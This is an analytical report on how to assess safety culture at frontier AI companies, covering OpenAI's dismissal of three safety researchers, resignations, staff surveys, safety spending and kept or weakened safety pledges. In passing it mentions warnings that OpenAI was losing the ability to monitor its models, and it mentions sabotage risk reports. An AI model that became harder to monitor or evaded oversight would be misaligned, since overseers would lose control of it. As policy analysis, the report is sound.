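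| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

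Korbak wrote that he was told the reason for his firing only in conversation, without details, and that "nothing was put in writing". He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source.

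The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that if conduct considered normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". They argued that they had no motive to leak, because The Information's article had harmed their attempt to agree limits between companies. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

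OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They claimed that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They added that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once.

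### Was it a pretext?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI fired all three at the same time. The differences aren't conclusive, since an inquiry into one leak could easily turn up three separate breaches. But OpenAI's explanation looks less convincing because the company first relied on a breach it wouldn't name and later played down two of the reasons it had reportedly given the researchers.

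OpenAI has a stronger case than many of its critics acknowledged. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and somebody had apparently talked about it. Anthropic also bars its staff from telling METR about model architectures, under an agreement that otherwise encourages them to share information. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that might have cleared the researchers. Anyone who has to talk to outside investigators about a sensitive incident would be wise to keep a copy of the messages.

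Above all, outsiders can't compare the dismissed employees with other staff. Suppose 100 employees had used unapproved messaging apps, 20 of them were outspoken critics, and OpenAI fired three. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance that all of them were critics would be 0.7%. But if the leak inquiry had good reason to look only at 30 people who were in touch with outside safety groups, and all 20 critics were among them, a random choice from those 30 would have a 28% chance of picking three critics. These numbers are invented, but the same three dismissals would look much more suspicious in the first case than in the second. OpenAI could settle part of the question by saying how many other people broke the same rules and what happened to them.

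SB 53 would not protect the researchers' talks with METR, but it might protect any warnings they gave their managers about models that can't be monitored, if those warnings described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the researchers sued over such warnings, OpenAI might have to prove that it would have fired them even without the warnings.

### What has happened since

OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out". Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed strong support whether or not it was sincere, so its later actions are more useful evidence.

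| Request in the letter | OpenAI's answer on 9 October | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside assessors the ongoing, employee-like access Altman had promised | It would embed assessors and announce details within weeks | It named four on 16 November, with much narrower access |
| Do not make models harder to monitor | Keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI | No evidence of a specific limit |
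| Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company | It encourages debate, and many researchers work with outside groups | Assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| Set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations | No direct answer | Terms for the four assessors, but apparently no public rules for other contacts |

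The first request soon led to another quarrel. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. During his last week at the company, Balesni had seen assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

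On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI does not seem to have published any answers.

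The three also warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal he was hearing from staff who were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but he is well placed to hear such concerns. Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had made no public comment. They might have been frightened, or they might have known of a good reason for the firings that they couldn't share.

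### Tests that need no verdict

It is more practical to ask whether OpenAI handled the dispute in a way that could satisfy a doubtful colleague than to decide whether it was right, which an assessor would end up guessing. The table applies that question to the October dismissals, using what both sides had made public by early December.

| Test | Mark | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company give the person specific reasons in writing? | No, by the researchers' account | Write "breach of trust" and nothing more |
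| Did somebody who doesn't answer to the executives involved review the decision? | No evidence | Hire a law firm that depends on its business |
| May the person criticise the company publicly? | Yes, apart from confidential information | Treat almost everything as confidential |
| Did the company answer the substance of the person's concerns? | Two of the four requests | Agree with everything and do nothing |
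| Did it disclose how it treated others who broke the same rule? | No | Report only the cases that resemble this one |

For the fourth test, an answer counts if the company does what the person asked, refuses, or says what it will do and roughly when. OpenAI gets credit for reaffirming that staff may raise concerns and for promising news about assessors within weeks. Its general agreement about monitoring doesn't count. An assessor should repeat this test six months later and mark what the company has done.

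OpenAI deserves some credit for passing the third test. The researchers published their letter, gave interviews and accused the company of lying about its motives, and it does not appear to have threatened them. Under the agreements OpenAI used until May 2024, they might have had to choose between speaking out and keeping their shares. Meta would fail the same test in the case of Wynn-Williams.

A company could be right to fire someone and still fail most of these tests, or it could pass them all while punishing a critic. But a company with a good reason for the firing can easily pass the first two, so failing them is a bad sign.

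Employers have reason to say little in public, since they owe former staff some privacy and anything they write may turn up in court. But privacy can't explain keeping the details from the person concerned. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

If the company and the dismissed employee agreed, an outsider they chose together could read the file and publish two sentences, one on whether the evidence supports the company's stated reason for the dismissal and one on whether other employees who did the same thing kept their jobs. This would not require revealing any secrets, so if the employee accepted the arrangement and the company refused, the company could not easily cite confidentiality as its reason.

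### Resignations as evidence

People who resign in protest usually give up money and influence, so they are probably sincere. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth. That is good evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, but he could still have been mistaken.

Specific complaints are more useful than general alarm. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, so internal records could confirm or refute the second complaint. The company closed the team that week. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left, including at least two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired.

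A count of departing safety staff needs to be compared with departures among other staff. In the discussion of *OpenAI Exodus*, one person had used an AI prompt to estimate that 70% of a set of OpenAI's safety staff had left. A commenter changed the prompt to cover people working on making models more capable, and got 60%. Both figures are rough, and in a team of 20 the gap would be only two people. AI researchers change jobs often, so an outsider who counts only safety researchers will see what looks like an exodus at almost any AI company.

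Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had confided their fears and beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this. Her objection was specific and concerned a public business decision. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same month and published a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no example from Anthropic that an outsider could check. His letter is weak evidence about the company, though his seniority makes it hard to dismiss.

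Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, alarmed by the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in. He had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". He is one of the few people who can compare the two from the inside. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his view that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, a survey of staff attitudes would favour Anthropic even though, in his view, both companies were behaving irresponsibly.

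Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by publicly agreeing that the company's staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Hubinger wrote this under his own name, which suggests he didn't expect to lose his job for it.

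A fall in resignations may also mean that most of the worried employees have already left. Transformer found that only three of the ten research and policy contributors to a December 2023 OpenAI grants announcement were still at the company five months later.

### Leaks as evidence

Leaks can reveal what a company would never publish, but the leaker chooses what to include and usually has a motive. Leaks are most useful when they contain a document, as with OpenAI's exit agreements, or a claim that readers can check against later events.

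The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had already answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Constantin writes that, according to the House Democrats, this answer did not mention the warnings.

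If the report is accurate, it bears more directly on safety culture than the dispute over the three dismissals. Employees objected through the proper channel about a specific weakness, managers put the schedule first, and the weakness turned out to matter. A system for raising concerns can fail this way without anyone losing a job. When investigating any accident, an assessor can also ask whether anyone inside the company had warned about it and, if so, what answer they got.

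The Information's story about Astra was harder to use as evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist disputed it, outsiders could not inspect the model, and the story led to an investigation through which OpenAI lost three of its best-known safety researchers. A leak may also suggest that staff don't trust internal channels, but a leak from someone who just likes talking to reporters would look the same.

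### Companies with no visible quarrels

A lack of public dissent may mean that a company's staff have few concerns, or that they have no safe way to voice them. No safety researcher seems to have resigned in public protest from DeepSeek or Z.ai, two of China's leading AI developers, and no open letter from their staff has appeared. Judged by the number of public disputes alone, both would rate far above OpenAI. But neither has published a whistleblowing policy, and criticising an important company in China can carry political risks.

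Employees who don't complain publicly may still have objections. Many of OpenAI's critics before May 2024 had signed away the right to speak. Public complaints rose after the company dropped the clauses that restricted them, so an index that deducted points for each complaint would have lowered OpenAI's score for an improvement.

An assessor should mark DeepSeek and Z.ai "no record" on dissent, and count a lack of dissent in a company's favour only if its staff could object safely. Safe objection requires at least a public promise not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raise safety concerns, a law that protects staff who report dangers, and some current employees who criticise the company under their own names.

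The last condition can also be measured separately. An assessor would list the employees who publicly criticised the company's safety practices in a given year, then check what share still worked there twelve months later and compare that with the share for similar colleagues. A company could inflate the figure by encouraging mild criticism, so the list should include only people who named a decision or practice they thought was wrong, or who said that the company's safety plans were inadequate. Korbak would count against OpenAI. Hubinger also qualifies for the list, and in September 2027 anyone will be able to check whether he still works at Anthropic.

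## Staff surveys, report counts and safety spending

The employees who object in public are a small part of any company's staff. To learn about the others, outsiders would need to know how many people feel safe raising concerns, how many reports they file, and how much of the company's staff and computing power goes to safety. Frontier AI companies must already have some of these figures, but they publish almost none.

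### How other industries survey their staff

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has a standard safety culture survey. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation non-profit, it has about 55 questions, which staff answer on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The questions cover up to 11 aspects of safety culture, such as management's commitment, how the organisation handles risk, and whether it treats people who report mistakes fairly. Controllers, technicians and engineers also answer a section about operations. Respondents stay anonymous but give their main role, so an analyst can check whether managers have a more positive view of safety culture than controllers.

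HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary businesses. Ninety percent of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally. An AI executive's assurance that staff speak freely is therefore poor evidence that they do.

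England's National Health Service (NHS) surveys its staff every year, and hospital trusts have to take part. The autumn 2025 survey received 766,285 replies, a response rate of 49%, according to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*. NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England* explains that the health regulator uses the results to help decide whom to inspect. This is a sensible use of an imperfect measure, because inspectors can check whether a bad score is accurate. AI companies have no such inspectors, so a published survey would have to be more convincing on its own.

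The evidence that these surveys predict accidents is suggestive but weak. Researchers usually measure safety climate, which is how seriously staff think their employer takes safety. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* found that safety climate was related to accident risk only through job stress. It also cites a systematic review by Kalteh and colleagues, who concluded that improving safety climate can reduce accidents.

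Many studies survey workers only once, so the direction of cause is unclear. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of construction workers in Ethiopia, acknowledges that an injury may worsen a worker's opinion of the employer, rather than a poor safety climate causing the injury. Official records may also make badly run firms look safer than they are, because research by Probst and colleagues, which the job stress study also cites, linked poor safety climates to unreported accidents.

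Nobody seems to have tested whether staff surveys predict failures at frontier AI companies, and having so few companies would make this hard to test. An assessor can still use a survey as evidence of whether staff would report a problem.

### The 70% benchmark

The Future of Life Institute has proposed a benchmark for AI companies. It includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. No frontier AI company seems to have published such a survey.

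The wording of the question could decide whether a company passes. In the 2025 NHS survey, 71.1% of staff said they would feel secure raising safety concerns, according to the British charity Patient Safety Learning, which would put the NHS just above the line. But only 60.3% said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, which would put it well below. Only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address a safety concern, which the institute's survey question doesn't cover.

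The 71.1% also leaves out the half of the staff who didn't reply. If 68% of them would have agreed, the true figure for the whole workforce would be:

0.49 × 71.1% + 0.51 × 68% = 69.5%

A difference of about three percentage points between the two groups would therefore be enough to turn a pass into a failure.

Fear can distort the survey result much more. Suppose 640 of an AI company's 1,000 employees feel safe raising concerns and 360 don't. Those 360 may suspect that the company can identify them, so they may ignore the survey or answer falsely.

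| What happens | Replies | Replies that say "safe" | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |
| 60% of those who feel safe reply, but only 40% of the others | 528 | 384 | 73% |
| A quarter of the frightened people who reply also say they feel safe | 528 | 420 | 80% |

The bias can also make the result look worse than it is, because angry people may be more likely to reply. If 75% of staff feel safe, but only 50% of them reply while 70% of those who feel unsafe do, the published result would be that 68% feel safe.

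An assessor can avoid guessing what staff who didn't reply think by counting them all as disagreeing. A company where 90% reply and 78% of those agree would still pass, since 0.9 × 78% is just over 70%. The NHS would get 35%. This test is harsh, but two assessors would get the same answer, and it gives companies a reason to get more staff to reply. It doesn't detect false answers, so an outside organisation should run the survey and keep the individual responses.

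The company-wide average can also hide the answers of safety staff, which matter most. If 50 of the 1,000 employees work on safety and all of them are afraid to speak, the company could still score 95%. Separate results for safety staff would be more informative, but in a team of six, even anonymous results may reveal who said what. The survey organisation could combine small teams until each group has at least ten people.

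### What counts as credible retaliation

The second half of the benchmark is harder to apply. The Future of Life Institute's own list of recent cases includes a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a British tribunal dismissed her claims. A Google DeepMind engineer has gone to a tribunal alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work. Google disputes this. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but it gave an unrelated reason.

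People disagree in the same way about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. An assessor would record no credible cases if they accept OpenAI's account and three if they believe the researchers.

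An assessor could list every public allegation from the past 24 months and mark each as upheld, rejected, settled or undecided, instead of deciding which are credible. The list should also include the size of the workforce, because a company as large as Google will nearly always have a few allegations, while a small developer might have none even if it treats critics worse.

### What insiders have said without an official survey

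Some frontier AI insiders told AIWI in interviews that they suspected official reporting channels were useless or even a trap. One insider felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more worried than their average colleague, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are. But they are useful for designing a survey, because one that asked only about dismissal would miss the consequences the second insider expected.

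AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core questions take about five minutes, and respondents don't have to name their employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. On the same page, AIWI promises to collect no metadata and says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which might worry the people it most wants to hear from. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies. It doesn't seem to have published any results as of early December 2026.

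Some companies may not welcome outsiders who ask their staff questions. Transformer reported that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, apparently after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

A striking percentage from an outside poll may mean little. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns. Movchan Agency, which ran the poll, asked workers whether they had ever stayed silent in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass for that reason would count towards the 82%. The poll also covered AI workers in general, so it can't be used to judge any particular frontier company.

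### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Staff sometimes make their opinions public without a survey. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

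The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissidents, but much weaker evidence that employees can safely oppose their managers, because many of the managers agreed with it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees therefore risked far less by signing this letter than the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn* had risked two years earlier.

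To compare companies, an assessor would need to divide the number of signers at each one by the number of staff who could have signed. At Google, those staff might be everyone at DeepMind or everyone at the company, and the choice would greatly change the result. Even with an agreed figure, someone could have left the letter unsigned because they disagreed with it, disliked the wording or never saw it.

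Staff can be more candid in private. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper drew on a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said some staff were urging executives to pause development. People in a group chat tend to share each other's views, so "all" is probably an exaggeration. But the messages suggest that an outsider who counted only public complaints would have underestimated the concern inside Anthropic.

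### Why few reports can be a bad sign

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems its staff notice and how likely they are to report each one. A company would get ten reports if its staff noticed 20 problems and reported half of them, or if they noticed 100 and reported a tenth.

For example, in a survey publicised by a European pilots' association, 83% of pilots at cargo airlines and 76% at low-cost airlines said that pilots there were tired at work, EUbusiness reports. Few were comfortable filing a fatigue report, so an airline that counted only those reports would underestimate its pilots' fatigue.

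Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether a high count of internal reports is usually good or bad news. They analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper lawsuits, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reports mainly reflected misconduct.

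The differences were modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* summarises a 2018 version of the study, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The measure of use included the number of reports, how much detail they contained and how often managers followed them up. An outsider can't use differences this small to decide whether one company's count is healthy.

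The study also doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, since a well-run company might encourage reporting and obey the law for other reasons. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems and benefits from evidence that they work. But the finding is a good reason not to mark down an AI company simply for disclosing many reports.

A total is also of little use unless the company separates safety concerns from other reports. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. If an AI company's reports followed the same pattern, about 110 out of 200 would be about personnel and 16 about workplace safety, and even those 16 might concern physical hazards such as blocked fire exits rather than dangerous models.

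### What a company could publish about reports

Outcome figures are common in some other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish such figures every year.

The institute gave all nine AI developers in its July 2026 index 0 out of 10 for measuring the outcomes of reports. Anthropic was one of them, but its board receives quarterly updates under its published policy, so the company presumably at least counts the reports. California's reports, due from 2027, won't name companies, so outsiders will still depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

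The table uses invented numbers to show what a useful yearly disclosure might contain. It follows AIWI's list of suggested figures and adds a comparison for departures.

| Figure | Example | How a reader could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety reports received | 24, of which 11 were anonymous | A rising anonymous share may mean that trust is falling |
| Reports resolved within 90 days | 17 | Shows whether staff wait months for an answer |
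| Reports that led to a change | 8 | Shows whether reporting achieves anything |
| Retaliation complaints | 2, of which the company upheld 1 | Gives a minimum, since some people won't complain |
| Named reporters still employed a year later | 11 of 13, compared with 88% of similar staff | May reveal pressure to leave that nobody complained about |
| Reporters satisfied with the process | 12 of the 18 who answered | Helps to detect reports that the company closed too quickly |
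| Staff who know how to report a safety concern | 71% | Helps to explain a low count |

With numbers this small, one or two people can change a percentage a lot. Eleven out of 13 is 85%, which looks worse than 88%, but if one more person had stayed it would have been 92%. The company would need to combine several years of data before anyone could draw a conclusion about departures. It might also have to give some figures as "fewer than five" so that colleagues can't work out who made a report.

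A staff survey could make the number of reports more useful. If ten people reported a safety problem and an honest survey showed that half of those who noticed one had reported it, about 20 people probably noticed one. The same ten reports would be much more worrying if the survey showed that only one in ten had reported it.

### How much goes to safety

A company could also report how much of its staff, money or computing power it devotes to safety. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three said how many people worked on them.

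Z.ai's answer deserves some credit, but its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around the model's restrictions. The institute had asked companies to distinguish this from longer-term research into whether people can control more capable models. By contrast, Anthropic told the institute that it originated as a safety research lab, so it could plausibly count a large share of its researchers as safety staff, including some whose work also makes its models more capable.

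Spending figures can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI told the institute that its non-profit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and basic safety research, but OpenAI didn't give separate figures for the two areas in its answer. The money also comes from the foundation, so it doesn't show how much the company itself spends on making its models safe.

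Computing power may be the most informative of the three, because AI researchers need it for experiments and the people training the next product also want it. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but no frontier AI company seems to publish the share its safety teams use. A published share would need a careful definition. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and its safety researchers use 16.

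| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 16 | 1.6% |
| The above, plus testing models before release | 30 | 3% |
| The above, plus training models to refuse harmful requests | 70 | 7% |
| The above, plus filters that screen users' messages | 150 | 15% |

All four figures could be honest. The company could also make the first one look better by calculating it from a different total. If the company uses 80 units for research experiments of every kind, the same 16 units are 20% of its research computing.

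A checkable criterion would require the company to name the teams it counts as safety teams, give the number of people in each, and state what share of the company's computing power they used during the year. The company should keep the same definitions from year to year, or recalculate earlier figures when the definitions change. Employees could then recognise a false claim about their own team, and outsiders could see whether safety's share was shrinking as the company grew.

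The company could also publish how much computing power its safety teams requested and how much they received. A team that asked for 40 units and got 16 is in a different position from one that asked for 16 and got them all. Requests may still understate what a team needs, because a team that expects a refusal may ask for less.

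## Whether a company keeps its safety promises

Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises even if it publishes no figures on safety spending. Promises are useful criteria because the company has already said what it will do, and often by when. If a company promised computing power to a safety team, an assessor can check whether the team received it without having to decide how much the team deserves.

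Most disputes over broken promises are really about wording. An assessor can avoid many of them by keeping a ledger and filling in most of it on the day the company makes the promise:

- the exact words, with a saved copy of the page
- the date of the promise and its deadline
- any escape clause, meaning a condition that releases the company
- the evidence that would show whether the company kept it
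- the outcome, which the assessor adds later.

Companies' own progress reports are a poor substitute for checking each promise. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments by describing its work with METR and Apollo Research, its rewards for people who find security flaws, and similar activities. To learn whether OpenAI kept a particular promise, a reader would still have to compare the promise's wording and deadline with that list.

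### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment of superintelligent AI. The pledge was to this work as a whole, though many people remember it as a promise to the superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) calls the team only OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed the deadline.

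*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team got far less than 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

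The three readings imply very different amounts of computing power. Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year. By the time OpenAI closed the team about ten months later, the team should have received about 17 units under the first reading, 4 under the second, and perhaps only 1 under the third.

OpenAI then broadened the pledge. On 31 July 2024 it told senators that it would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote that the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company", and he presented this as what OpenAI had said all along. But the 2023 announcement described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If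 that existing work counts too, OpenAI could meet the pledge with little research on superintelligence. Unless OpenAI publishes figures, nobody outside the company will be able to check in July 2027 whether it kept the pledge.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

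METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

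The promise involved more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta and xAI had both published frameworks, so an assessor who checked only whether one existed would have passed them.

It is harder to check whether a company has kept a promise that has no deadline. In 2023, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but the commitments didn't say how soon. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. The delay mattered because people were already using the model, but Google could still say it had kept its promise.

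### Promises that companies kept

The most demanding promise Anthropic kept was to apply its "ASL-3" protections against model misuse and theft once a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected the security measures alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. It put the protections into effect in May 2025, but it later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological safeguards, so the promise should be recorded as kept with a qualification.

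When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it would publish a disclosure framework within weeks, and it did.

Some promises are easy to keep. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals from its new safety roadmap: to launch ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than completing it, and outsiders can't read the report. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones.

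### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training a model if the model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows that this exception was broader than the one in the original 2023 policy, which applied only in an "extreme emergency".

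In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the strongest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

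Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are racing and some have poor safeguards. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it hasn't promised to.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The company also said that governments had been slow to act, that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

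The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said such changes were a "moving goalpost" and had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The criticism may still be right, and anyone can check it by comparing the two texts.

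Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to keep a promise it wouldn't honour. They still fault the company for letting people believe the old promise was binding. They also argue that keeping the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its own models added little risk. But Anthropic has much the same incentive under version 3.4, because it can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors.

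The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly.

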